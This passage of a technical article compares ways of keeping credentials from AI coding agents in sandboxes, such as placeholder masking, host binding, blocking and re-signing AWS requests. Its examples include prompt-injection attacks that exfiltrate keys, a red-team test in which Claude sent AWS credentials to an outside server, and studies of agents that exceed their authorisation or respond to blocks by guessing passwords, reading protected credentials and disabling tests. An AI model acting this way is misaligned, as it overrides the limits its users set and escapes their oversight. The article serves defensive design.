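Cloudflare's sandboxes can also add credentials without a placeholder. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes outbound handlers, code that runs outside the sandbox and holds its secrets. The sandboxed program sends a request without a credential, and the handler adds one. Grepular's tool does the same with headers that the user lists in a configuration file. If a program in that tool's container ignores the proxy settings, its request goes out without the header, and the service refuses access.

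The two designs differ most in where the real value can end up. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent open a public GitHub issue containing the placeholder. A proxy that replaces the placeholder anywhere in the request would publish the real token, while one that only overwrites the authentication header would leave the harmless placeholder in the issue.

| | Replacing a placeholder | Overwriting a header |
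|---|---|---|
| What the program must send | The placeholder, in a place where the proxy looks for it | Any request to a listed host |
| Where the real value can go | Anywhere the proxy searches, possibly including the body | Only the header that the proxy writes |
| What happens to a different token in the header | The proxy forwards it unchanged | The proxy replaces it |
| What the proxy must know about the service | Little beyond its host name | Which header the service reads, and in what format |

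Overwriting also prevents some accidental uses of a stronger credential. In Dhuri's experiment, one of the agents tried an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. Docker's proxy would replace such a token with the configured one in an HTTPS request to a listed GitHub host. This is inconvenient for a developer who wants to test the application with a second account, because the proxy would overwrite that account's token too. Docker forwards plain HTTP requests with any credentials the program supplied left unchanged.

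Docker uses placeholders for custom secrets, which cover services outside its built-in list and programs that check a key's format at start-up. The sandbox gets either a generated value that begins with `sbx-cs-` or a placeholder the developer chooses. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* says the proxy replaces this value anywhere in the request, and recommends custom secrets for services that expect a key in the request body. The current version says the proxy replaces it only in named headers on HTTPS requests, not in the body. Custom secrets no longer suit services that read the key from the body, but the proxy also no longer inserts the real key when a placeholder appears in the text of an issue.

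Anthropic says Claude Code's proxy substitutes the real credential for the placeholder "inside request contents". A developer should assume that this includes the request body until a test with a fake credential shows otherwise.

The real value can also come back in a response, for example when a service repeats the request's headers in an error message. After adding a custom secret to a request, Docker's proxy searches the response's headers and body for the value and masks it before the response reaches the sandbox. It recognises the value in its original form and when it is JSON-escaped, percent-encoded or base64-encoded. It returns an error for partial responses and for compressed or encoded content that it doesn't support. Docker warns that the filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages and can miss a secret that the service has split or transformed. Masking can also make a response unreadable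 to the program that requested it.

### Host binding: from 18 pairs to three

Masking keeps a key from an attacker's server only if the proxy doesn't replace the placeholder in requests to that server. In Claude Code, a host must be on both the domain allowlist and the credential's `injectHosts` list to receive the real value. If a masked credential has no `injectHosts` list, the proxy adds the real value to requests to any domain in `allowedDomains`.

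Suppose the developer masks three credentials: the GitHub token, the npm token and a token for Sentry, an error-tracking service. The agent also needs to read documentation and download tools, so the allowlist has six domains: `api.github.com`, `github.com`, `registry.npmjs.org`, `sentry.io`, `nodejs.org` and `docs.example.com`.

| Credential | Hosts that can receive it without binding | Host after binding |
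|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | All six | `api.github.com` |
| npm token | All six | `registry.npmjs.org` |
| Sentry token | All six | `sentry.io` |
| Total credential-host pairs | 18 | 3 |

The agent doesn't need the other 15 pairs, and each could leak a key. For example, an injected instruction could make the agent include the GitHub placeholder in an error report to Sentry. Without binding, the proxy would replace the placeholder with the working GitHub token, and anyone with access to the stored reports could read it. Binding would leave the placeholder in the report.

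Binding also keeps the number of pairs from growing when the allowlist does. Claude Code merges allowed domains from different settings files, normally including the repository's own. If a repository adds a seventh domain, the rules imply that three unbound credentials gain three more pairs, for a total of 21, while the bound credentials still have three. An organisation or user can also turn on `strictAllowlist`, which makes Claude Code refuse unlisted hosts without asking. According to Anthropic's changelog, project settings have not been able to extend a strict allowlist since 29 September 2026.

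Docker automatically binds the credentials for each of its built-in services to one or more hosts. Its GitHub service covers six domains, including `gist.github.com` and `raw.githubusercontent.com`. It doesn't cover `npm.pkg.github.com`, where GitHub hosts npm packages, so an agent that installs private packages from there needs a custom secret for that host.

Docker also has a separate approval step for third-party agent packages, which it calls kits. The first time a kit requests a credential, Docker asks the user to approve both the credential and the domains that can receive it. In an automated build, where nobody can answer, the sandbox starts without the credential. The build may then fail because it can't log in, but the kit can't get a credential without approval.

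Wildcards weaken binding. In Docker's custom secrets, `*.example.com` covers names one level below `example.com`, and `**.example.com` covers names at any depth. This is convenient for a company's own services, but on a hosting platform that lets customers choose a subdomain, an attacker could register one that matches.

A host can also fail to match because of how it is written. In Claude Code, an IPv6 address goes in brackets in `allowedDomains` but without brackets in `injectHosts`. If it had brackets in both, the connection would work but the proxy would never add the credential. `claude doctor` reports `injectHosts` entries that can't match.

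### Masking a whole file or part of it

Without an `extract` pattern, Claude Code replaces the entire contents of a masked file with one placeholder. This works for a file that contains only a single token, but it would break `hosts.yml`, because `gh` also reads a host name, a user and other settings from that file. With the pattern, Claude Code replaces only the token and leaves the rest readable.

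Masking works the same way for environment variables. `NPM_TOKEN` contains only a token, so Claude Code can replace the whole value. `DATABASE_URL` contains a user name, a host and a database name as well as a password. If the pattern captures only the password, the application can still parse the connection string. However, most database connections don't pass through an HTTP proxy that could put the real password back.

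A text pattern isn't enough for a secret inside a JSON Web Token (JWT). A JWT is a signed token with named fields, called claims, such as the account it belongs to and the time it expires. The claims are encoded, so a search for `api_key` in the token's text would find nothing. Claude Code can decode the JWT and mask selected claims:

```json
{
  "name": "SERVICE_JWT",
  "mode": "mask",
  "decode": "jwt",
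  "maskClaims": ["api_key"],
  "injectHosts": ["api.example.com"]
}
```

Before masking, the decoded claims might be:

```json
{"sub": "shop-tests", "exp": 1798761600, "api_key": "real-key-example"}
```

A program in the sandbox would find:

```json
{"sub": "shop-tests", "exp": 1798761600, "api_key": "sentinel-b20d58"}
```

The program can still check when the token expires. It may not be able to verify the signature, because changing a claim invalidates it. An entry can use `extract` or `decode`, but not both.

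Partial masking protects only what the developer identifies as secret. A password in a comment or a second token under another name can stay readable in the same file. Whole-file masking avoids this risk, but it works only if the program reading the file doesn't need a particular format.

### When the pattern finds nothing

A pattern can stop matching even if nobody changes the Claude Code settings. A new version of a tool might rename the field that holds its token, or a developer might log in again with a different method that changes the file's format.

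By default, Claude Code then gives a warning and skips the entry, so sandboxed commands can read the real file and its token. Because the program keeps working, the developer may not notice that the token is exposed. Anthropic explains that this default suits credentials that may legitimately be absent. For example, `gh` often keeps its token in the system keychain, in which case `hosts.yml` has no token to hide.

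The setting `"onExtractNoMatch": "deny"`, used in the example above, blocks the file or removes the variable if the pattern finds nothing. This is the safer choice whenever the secret might be present, because the worst result is a failed login, which will prompt someone to check the pattern.

Neither setting helps if the pattern matches the wrong text. For example, if it captures the user name, Claude Code will replace that and leave the token readable. Anthropic suggests checking the result by asking Claude to run `cat ~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` in the sandbox and looking for the placeholder. A developer should do this first with a fake token in the file, because a failed mask would send a real token to the model and save it in the transcript.

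### When Claude Code blocks the file instead

Claude Code can make placeholder copies only of individual text files. If a "mask" entry names a directory or uses a wildcard pattern, or if the file is larger than 8 MiB or isn't UTF-8 text, Claude Code blocks access instead. A single "mask" entry for `~/.ssh` therefore blocks the whole directory, and a developer who wants to mask the files in it needs a separate entry for each one.

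On macOS, Claude Code blocks every masked file instead of making a placeholder copy. The settings at the start of this section would therefore stop `gh` from accessing `hosts.yml` on a Mac, just as a "deny" entry would. If a team shares these settings, the agent may be able to open pull requests on Linux but not on macOS.

| Situation | What a sandboxed command finds |
|---|---|
| Linux or WSL2 (Linux on Windows), and the pattern matches the token | A copy with the placeholder |
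| Linux or WSL2, and the pattern matches nothing | The real file by default; no access with `"onExtractNoMatch": "deny"` |
| Directory, wildcard pattern, file over 8 MiB or file that isn't UTF-8 text | No access |
| macOS, with file system isolation on | No access, whether or not the pattern would match |
| "Mask" entry in a repository's settings | The real file, because Claude Code ignores the entry |

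On macOS, Claude Code can still mask environment variables. `gh` accepts a token in `GH_TOKEN`, so a Mac user can set that variable before starting Claude Code and mask it. `gh` may still fail, because it verifies certificates through a macOS system service that the sandbox normally blocks. The setting `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` gives sandboxed commands access to that service, but Anthropic warns that it could also let data leave the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes doesn't need to mask a file, because its proxy gets the token from the Mac's keychain or from a command run on the host.

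In an organisation's managed settings, the automatic switch to blocking is also weaker than an explicit "deny" entry. A "deny" entry for a file stops users from turning off the file system isolation that blocking depends on, but a "mask" entry doesn't, even if Claude Code has fallen back to blocking. An administrator who wants to block a directory should therefore use "deny" rather than rely on the fallback.

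### Why a repository cannot authorise a mask

A repository can add "deny" entries but can't authorise masks, because masking lets the proxy send a real credential to another machine. If it could, an attacker could publish a repository that masks one of the developer's credentials and lists the attacker's server as the destination. The proxy would then send the real credential to that server, even though the agent never saw it.

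Claude Code therefore accepts "mask" entries only from the user's settings, an organisation's managed settings and settings that the user passes with `--settings`. The same restriction applies to `tlsTerminate`, because a repository could otherwise supply a CA whose private key an attacker holds, and the attacker could then impersonate websites to the sandboxed programs.

A team may put its masking settings in the repository so that everyone gets them, not realizing that under this rule Claude Code ignores those entries. The real credential then stays readable unless another rule protects the file. The team can put a "deny" entry in the repository as minimum protection. For variables, though, "deny" overrides "mask" wherever either appears, so a shared "deny" entry for `NPM_TOKEN` also prevents individual developers from masking it.

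Managed settings can reach a developer's machine through Anthropic's servers. On 28 August 2026, Claude Code began asking users to approve any of these settings that terminated TLS or injected credentials. On 31 October, it dropped the prompt for Team and Enterprise accounts when the settings come from Anthropic's API. A Team or Enterprise administrator can therefore turn on masking without each developer's approval, so it matters more who controls that administrator's account. Claude Code now refuses a stored copy of these settings if it can't verify it.

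If a managed entry contains a mistake, Claude Code usually blocks access to the credential. When the path and mode are valid but the `extract` pattern has no parentheses to mark the secret, it denies access and gives a warning. When the path or mode is invalid, it discards the entry, so a misspelled mode can leave the credential unprotected.

Users can also start Claude Code without loading their own settings file. Sandboxed commands still can't read the real contents of files that the user settings mask, but the proxy no longer adds the real values. Claude Code drops the user's masks on variables, which leaves those variables exposed unless another settings file denies them.

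### Version differences

Claude Code added its blocking setting in v2.1.187, which Anthropic's weekly notes list for the week of 22 June 2026. File masking followed on 4 August in v2.1.221. By the end of that week, Claude Code could also mask part of a variable or one claim of a JWT, and re-sign requests to AWS (Anthropic, 2026, changes in v2.1.220 to v2.1.224). TLS termination, which masking depends on, remains experimental.

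On a team where people update at different times, some may still be running versions before v2.1.221. Those versions don't support file masking, and they discard invalid credential entries in managed settings instead of turning them into denials. An organisation that needs to protect a file on older installations should deny access to it until everyone has updated.

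## Credentials that a simple placeholder cannot replace

A proxy can replace a placeholder with the real credential only if the program using that credential sends it unchanged in a request the proxy can read. The GitHub token meets this condition because `gh` copies it into a header and sends it over HTTPS. The npm token also meets it, but the other three credentials on the example machine don't.

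| Credential | What the program sends | Can the proxy read it? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | The token | Yes |
| npm token | The token | Yes |
| AWS key pair | The access key ID and a signature made with the secret key | Yes, but the secret key isn't there |
| SSH private key | A signature made with the key | No, because SSH has its own encryption |
| Database password | The password, or a value computed from it | No, because most database drivers ignore the proxy |

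Over HTTPS, git normally joins the user name and token and encodes them in base64, so a proxy that searches only for the literal placeholder would miss it. The proxy can instead decode the header or overwrite it. When a client uses the credential to sign a request, the proxy has to make a new signature, because a signature can't be decoded.

### AWS keys: signing the request again

An AWS key pair consists of an access key ID, which identifies the key, and a secret access key, which signs requests. The signing method is Signature Version 4 (SigV4). To sign a request, the `aws` command-line tool does the following:

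1. It writes out the request's method, path, query, selected headers and a hash of the body in a standard form.
2. It hashes that text and combines the result with the time, date, region and service to make the "string to sign".
3. It derives a signing key from the secret access key.
4. It computes the signature and puts it in the `Authorization` header, next to the access key ID.

The last two steps use HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message and returns a value from which nobody can recover the key:

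```text
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, date)
k2          = HMAC(k1, region)
k3          = HMAC(k2, service)
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if its result differs. It also rejects most requests that arrive more than five minutes after their timestamp.

If the developer masks both keys, a program in the sandbox produces a header like this one (with invented values):

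```http
Authorization: AWS4-HMAC-SHA256 Credential=sentinel-71ac0e/20261205/eu-west-1/s3/aws4_request, SignedHeaders=host;x-amz-content-sha256;x-amz-date, Signature=9b1f...
```

The header doesn't contain the secret access key, so the proxy can't replace a placeholder secret there. Inserting the real access key ID wouldn't be enough, because the program signed the request with a placeholder secret. Claude Code's proxy therefore recognises the placeholder ID and re-signs the request with the real keys.

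This is why the developer has to mask both variables. If they mask only the secret, the header contains the real ID, so the proxy doesn't recognise the request and AWS rejects the signature. Masking only the ID leaves the secret readable in the sandbox.

Anthropic describes this pairing for environment variables, but the example machine keeps its keys in `~/.aws/credentials`. The developer can set them as variables before starting Claude Code, mask the variables and block the file. To let the agent use a storage bucket named `shop-assets`, the user settings would include:

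```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["shop-assets.s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com"],
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "files": [
        { "path": "~/.aws/credentials", "mode": "deny" }
      ],
      "envVars": [
        {
          "name": "AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["shop-assets.s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com"]
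        },
        {
          "name": "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["shop-assets.s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com"]
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code links these two names automatically, along with `AWS_SESSION_TOKEN` if the keys are temporary. For variables with other names, the developer has to list the pair under `awsPairs`.

A re-signed request has all the permissions of the real key, so the agent could still delete files from the bucket. Some proxies can limit what the agent does. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* includes a policy that lets a sandbox call AI models on Amazon Bedrock but do nothing else there. OpenShell can also obtain temporary keys for an AWS role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on. A role that can only read the bucket would prevent the deletion even if the proxy's rules were too loose.

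### AWS requests that still fail

Claude Code's proxy can't re-sign streaming uploads, presigned URLs or requests that use SigV4A, a variant of SigV4 for several regions.

A streaming upload sends a file in chunks. AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header* describes a signed form in which the client signs the headers first, then signs each chunk using the previous signature. AWS's example sends a 65 KB file as chunks of 64 KB, 1 KB and zero bytes. If the client signs the headers with a placeholder key, all three chunk signatures are wrong too. To fix them, the proxy would have to rewrite signatures throughout the body as the file passes through.

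Aembit, which sells access control for software, says its proxy does this, so the limit comes from particular products rather than from SigV4. OpenShell can sign only the headers and let the body through. The signature then doesn't cover the file's contents, although TLS still protects them in transit.

These failures can be confusing because the agent may be able to download files from the bucket but not upload them. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin*, the documentation for another re-signing proxy, warns that current AWS libraries stream S3 uploads by default and recommends setting the client option `requestChecksumCalculation` to `WHEN_REQUIRED`. This should also help in Claude Code, because the client then sends an ordinary upload where it can.

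A presigned URL carries its signature in the address, so anyone with the link can use it until it expires, which can take up to seven days according to AWS's *Authentication methods*. A program can create the link without sending a request, so the proxy can't correct the signature before the agent shares the link. The developer can create the link outside the sandbox, but should treat it as a credential.

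With SigV4A, the client derives a key pair from the secret access key, and AWS checks the signature with the public key. AWS libraries switch to this method automatically for some requests, such as those to an S3 address that covers several regions. Using a bucket's own regional address avoids SigV4A.

By default, Claude Code's proxy returns an error for all three kinds of request. The `sigv4` setting can make it forward them instead, but AWS will still reject them. Forwarding helps only if a tool handles AWS's error messages better than the proxy's.

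### SSH keys: allowing use without copying

In an SSH login, the client uses its private key to sign data unique to the connection, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. The client can't produce a valid signature from a placeholder in the key file. It also never sends the private key, so a web proxy can't fix the login by replacing the placeholder with the real key in transit.

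The usual alternative is `ssh-agent`, a program unrelated to AI agents that holds private keys and signs on behalf of other programs. Smallstep's *ssh agent explained* notes that programs contact it through a Unix socket, a connection point for processes on the same machine. SSH agent forwarding lets a sandbox or remote machine use the `ssh-agent` on the developer's computer.

Docker automatically forwards the host's `ssh-agent` into the sandbox if `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` points to it. Processes in the sandbox can then request signatures, but they can't read or copy the key. This is enough for git to push over SSH and sign commits.

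A malicious install script can request signatures too. While the sandbox runs, the script could log in to any server that accepts a loaded key and that the network policy allows. But it couldn't use the key later from another machine, as it could with a stolen key file. Loading a single key that can access only one repository would limit the damage further.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) write in *CapSeal* that restrictions on forwarding are hard to enforce. In their prototype, a separate program called a broker holds the key and runs the SSH command itself. Each permission specifies the server, the user, how the command must begin and the maximum number of arguments. The broker also checks the server's identity against a stored key. These checks prevent an injected instruction from using the SSH key on another server, but the agent has to request each action through the broker instead of using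 SSH freely.

Forwarding is a poor fit for Claude Code's sandbox. On Linux, an optional filter blocks Unix sockets, and the only setting that allows them, `allowAllUnixSockets`, allows all of them. If Docker's socket is among them, a sandboxed command could take control of the host. Without the filter, sandboxed commands may be able to contact `ssh-agent` and use a key it has loaded, even if the key file is blocked. On macOS, the developer can allow one socket, but git's SSH connections still fail because they can't authenticate to the sandbox proxy.

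For code hosting, the developer can avoid these problems by switching the repository's address from SSH to HTTPS and using a GitHub token. Docker's proxy writes the token into requests to `github.com`. In Claude Code, the developer should first test whether the proxy recognises the placeholder after git has encoded it. The SSH key can then stay blocked, and the developer can log in to any servers from an ordinary terminal.

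### A git proxy with a narrower credential

A proxy that inspects git requests can also limit what the agent does with a repository. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a cloud sandbox. Git in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether a push goes to the configured branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

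Unlike a placeholder, the credential in the sandbox is a working login for the proxy, though not for GitHub. If an injected instruction told the agent to push to the main branch, the push would fail unless main was the session's configured branch. The agent could still push harmful code to the permitted branch, so somebody has to review the changes before merging them.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a gateway that takes the place of the central repository. The agent can commit, branch and merge as usual, but its pushes go to the gateway, which acts as a "delayed proxy" to the central repository. The delay allows time for review but adds a step before colleagues can see the work. Both designs cover only git, so commands such as `gh pr create` need a separate solution.

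### Database passwords and the proxy

Masking only the password in `DATABASE_URL` keeps the connection string in a form that the application can read:

```text
postgres://shop:sentinel-c83f10@db.example.com:5432/shop
```

Most database drivers ignore the proxy and try to connect directly, which fails inside the sandbox. On Linux the error is often "Network is unreachable". Adding `db.example.com` to the domain allowlist doesn't help, because the connection never reaches the program that checks the list.

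Routing the connection through a web proxy wouldn't solve the problem either. The proxy would have to understand the database's protocol, and the password may not be in the traffic. With PostgreSQL's current default login method, SCRAM, the client proves it knows the password by answering a challenge. An answer computed from a placeholder would be wrong, much like an AWS signature made with a placeholder key.

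A separate test database is usually the best alternative. In Claude Code on Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private `localhost`, so it can't connect directly to a database running elsewhere on the machine. A test script can instead start a temporary database, run the tests and stop the database, all within one command. On macOS, `allowLocalBinding` lets the agent connect to a database outside the sandbox, but it also exposes every other service listening on `localhost` to the agent.

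If a task needs the real database, the developer can exempt one script from the sandbox, require approval for each run and read the script before approving it.

### Secrets that a program uses or checks locally

Programs use some secrets internally and never send them anywhere. Suppose the shop application signs its login cookies with a secret from `.env`. If the developer masks this secret, local tests may still pass because the application signs and checks the cookies with the same placeholder, but a server with the real secret would reject those cookies. If the application uses a secret to decrypt a configuration file, decryption will fail immediately with a placeholder.

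A program outside the sandbox could sign data, as `ssh-agent` does for commits, but any process that can contact it could request signatures. Decrypting files outside the sandbox is less useful if the decrypted file contains other credentials, because the agent could read them. In both cases, using a key made only for development is simpler.

Other programs check a credential's format before they send it, and may refuse to start if, for example, an API key doesn't begin with `sk-`. With Docker's custom secrets, the developer can choose a placeholder that passes the check. In Claude Code, an `extract` pattern can keep the prefix and replace only the rest, but the result won't satisfy a program that checks the key's length or a built-in checksum. A realistic placeholder can also trigger a secret scanner, so it helps to include a word such as `placeholder` if the format allows.

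### OAuth sign-in on the host

When a program signs in through OAuth, the service sends it a new token, which the program usually saves. If this happens inside the sandbox, the real token arrives in a response, so replacing placeholders in outgoing requests doesn't protect it.

Docker avoids this by running the sign-in on the host for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The proxy keeps the token, renews it and adds it to requests, so the sandbox never receives it. The developer doesn't have to create and store an API key.

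This protection doesn't extend to third-party agent packages, even those based on a built-in agent. If the user signs in from inside a sandbox running one of these packages, the sandbox stores the real token. Docker recommends using a stored API key with these packages if the service supports one. A package can also set `passthrough: true`, which sends the real token into the sandbox, so a developer should check for this setting before approving an OAuth login.

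### Approval at each use

The password manager 1Password can provide a virtual `.env` file, which it never writes to disk, and ask the developer for authorisation when a program tries to read it. The developer can approve the request when starting the application and refuse it when the agent is only searching the project.

The approval prompt may not show which program will receive the secret, especially if the agent started the application. The method also doesn't control what happens to the secret after the developer approves its release. The program receives the real value and could print it in a log or an error message that the agent then reads.

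A program that uses an SSH key never receives the secret, but one approval may cover more than one use. According to 1Password, approving a key for a forwarded session also authorises new connections made with that key from the same remote environment. An attacker who gains access to that environment as the same user could use the key to make connections without another prompt.

### Hardware-bound keys

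Ganesan proposes an Agent Authenticator, a separate program that would create a different key for each service and agent and keep it in the computer's security hardware, where nobody could copy it. A person would use a passkey (a login key held by their phone or computer) to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission expires. The program would sign routine requests within the mandate but ask for approval on the person's own device before risky actions. Each approval would cover one specific action.

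On the example machine, this could replace an ordinary forwarded `ssh-agent` with one whose signatures include a reference to the mandate. For AWS, the program would obtain short-lived credentials, so `~/.aws/credentials` would no longer need to hold a permanent key. An attacker who stole files from the machine would not get these hardware-held keys.

Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the system or measured how well it works. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature, so malicious code might still get the hardware to sign a request that the mandate allows. Services would also have to accept the new kind of login. People who see many approval requests may stop reading them carefully.

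### Development-only credentials

A separate, low-value credential works in every case above because the agent can hold the actual secret and no proxy has to understand the protocol. If an injected instruction makes the agent leak the credential, the attacker gets access only to the development resources it covers.

For the AWS pair, the developer can create keys in a separate test account that has no access to production. For SSH, a deploy key, which GitHub can limit to a single repository, can replace the developer's personal key. For the database, `.env` can contain the password for a local copy of the shop with invented customers:

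```text
DATABASE_URL=postgres://shop:dev-only@localhost:5432/shop_test
```

The developer has to maintain this separation. Copying production data into the test database or using its password elsewhere would make that password valuable again. A test account can also incur charges, so it needs a spending alert and limited permissions. Some services have no test mode, and some bugs appear only with production data, so the developer may need to run a few tasks outside the sandbox with the real credentials.

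## Choosing between blocking and masking for each credential

If a development-only credential won't work, the developer has to decide whether to block or mask the real one. To decide, the developer can list every credential on the machine and check whether the agent's task needs it, whether a proxy can swap a placeholder for the real value, how much harm its use could do, and whether a narrower credential would be enough.

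### Secrets by place and by name

Joshi separates secrets by place from secrets by name. Secrets by place are stored in login directories that tools use on every machine, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. Secrets by name are files and variables that can be identified only by their names, such as `.env`. On the example machine, the GitHub token, the AWS pair and the SSH key are secrets by place, while the database password and the npm token are secrets by name.

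Hiding a login directory seldom disrupts a project, because the project's own code rarely reads it, but hiding a `.env` file may stop the application from starting. Joshi weighs three policies. Hiding a single list of locations and file names everywhere gives strong protection but breaks projects. Hiding only what the user lists is flexible but protects little. The third policy is a compromise that hides the fixed login locations in every mode, with no way to reopen them, and applies name rules only where they already work without disrupting projects. Where the name rules don't apply, some secrets they would have hidden stay readable.

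The harness can let the agent read a project's own `.env` whenever that project is the working folder. This allows ordinary work to continue, but an injected instruction can also make the agent read the file. If the harness refuses access or asks for permission first, some ordinary work stops.

Other files mix a credential with settings that a tool reads on every call. Joshi notes that hiding git's global configuration makes every git command fail. For these files, the harness can hide only the credential or make the file read-only.

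The list of credential files should include copies. Rules that match file names often miss backups, such as a `.env` file with `.bak`, `~` or `(1)` added to its name. Old copies can also be valuable. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to tidy a folder of five files and also deletes `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. Credential files need backups even if a rule blocks the agent from reading them.

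The harness's own login also belongs on the list. The harness needs it to reach its model, but the commands it runs don't, so Joshi would always remove the variable that holds it from their environment.

None of this guarantees that every tool enforces the list. Joshi's rule is that the fixed locations where logins are stored must stay hidden from both commands and the harness's file tools in every mode. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, did not meet this rule.

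### Four questions for each credential

Whether an agent needs a credential depends on the agent's task, not on the developer's job. A developer may log in to AWS every day while the agent only edits the checkout page and runs local tests. Blocking the AWS keys then doesn't interfere with the agent's work. A credential that the task needs only at the start, such as an npm token for installing packages, doesn't have to stay available afterwards.

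If the task needs a credential, that credential can be masked only if a proxy can put the real value into the request, so the SSH key and the database password can't be masked.

The developer should judge the harm by the worst request the credential permits, even if the agent is unlikely to make it. If a token can only download npm packages, the worst outcome is that someone obtains the company's private code, but if it can publish them, someone could put malicious code on the machines of everyone who installs the next version.

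A narrower credential can reduce that harm by covering fewer resources, allowing fewer actions or expiring sooner. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a single-session token with reduced permissions. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's login.

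| What the answers show | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The task doesn't need the credential | Block it |
| A test version would do the job | Give the agent the test version and block the real one |
| The task needs it, a proxy can supply it, and the worst permitted request is tolerable | Mask it and bind it to the hosts that the task uses |
| The task needs it, but a proxy can't supply it or the worst request is intolerable | Block it, and have the developer do that step |

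A token that is too dangerous to mask may have a read-only version that is safe enough to mask, so it is worth looking for a narrower credential before ruling out masking.

### Use without possession: the confused deputy

Blocking prevents the agent from seeing the credential's value or using the credential. Masking hides the value, but the agent can still do anything the credential permits on the bound hosts.

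Blocking and masking protect equally well against theft. In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine task instructions but included a step to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network destinations work against this attack, because the user had typed the instruction and a filter looking for suspicious requests would find nothing unusual. Claude would have had nothing to send if the file had been blocked, and only a placeholder if it had been masked.

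If the prompt had told Claude to empty a storage bucket instead, blocking the keys would have made the command fail because it had no credentials. But if the developer had masked the keys and bound them to the bucket's host, the proxy would have signed the request and AWS would have deleted the files.

This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority misleads a trusted program into using its own authority. Here the deputy is the sandbox proxy. It checks that a request contains a valid placeholder and is going to a permitted host, but it has no way to check whose purpose the request serves. Requests that the agent makes under an injected instruction pass both checks, as do requests from a malicious install script in the same sandbox.

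Masking a credential doesn't narrow its permissions, so an agent can still have more access than its job requires. In the Cline project, which makes a coding agent, an agent that sorted incoming issues shared broad credentials with the system that released new versions. An attacker compromised the issue-sorting agent through prompt injection, which led to the unauthorised release of a package for a tool with millions of users. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) attributes the extent of the damage to the agent having more permissions than its job required.

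Agents also exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of assigned tasks, and that more reasoning didn't consistently help. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact record it needs, but it also queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. With a masked credential, the proxy would authenticate these extra requests too.

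Defenders of masking answer that least privilege and approval of actions can contain the problem. Least privilege is more dependable because the service enforces it. If a token can't delete a repository, GitHub rejects the request no matter who wrote it.

The developer can also limit what the agent can do with a service by giving it a custom tool. Anthropic describes tools that pass the agent's request to a program outside the sandbox, which contacts the service with the real credential. If the tool can only open pull requests, the agent can't use it to delete a branch. The outside program makes its own connection, so nothing has to intercept TLS. But someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service, whereas a masking proxy works with existing programs such as `gh`.

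Host binding is a coarser limit. Anthropic now regards a domain allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there. A GitHub token bound to `api.github.com` can't leak to another site, but the agent can still use it to copy private code into a public repository if the token's permissions allow it.

Requiring human approval protects less than it seems to. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. Its automatic alternative, a classifier model that reviews actions, catches only about 83% of overeager behaviour before it happens.

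Approval works better when prompts are rare. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84% because most commands no longer needed approval. The developer can then require approval for a few consequential actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule `Bash(git push *)` makes Claude Code ask before a push, even in the mode that otherwise runs sandboxed commands automatically. The rule matches the command's text, so it is useful for checking ordinary pushes but doesn't limit what a script can do with a masked token.

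### How agents react to a block

Blocking avoids the confused deputy problem, but tasks that need the blocked credential fail. The developer may respond by exempting a command from the sandbox or turning the sandbox off. The agent may also look for another way to finish the task, such as using another credential or, where the settings permit it, retrying outside the sandbox.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave when they get stuck, by introducing faults such as a read-only source folder or a missing package into 102 software repair tasks. Some of these faults were lasting barriers that only outside help could remove. In 98.6% of the runs with such a barrier, the agent gathered enough evidence to recognise it, after about 7.5 steps on average. It then made an average of about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit.

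In 3.89% of the runs, the agent attempted something unsafe after it had that evidence, such as guessing a password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test. The rate was 18.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and no higher than 4.2% for any of the other seven models. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash couldn't edit a folder that belonged to the administrator, so it tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, and then disabled the failing test.

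Agents behaved better when they had an accepted way to stop. Chen and colleagues gave them a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. Unsafe attempts fell to 0.68% of runs, and runs that reached the step limit fell to 6.7%. The tool had little effect on Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the smaller models, which used it in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting barrier. In ten runs, the tool also led an agent to give up on a fault that would have cleared on another try.

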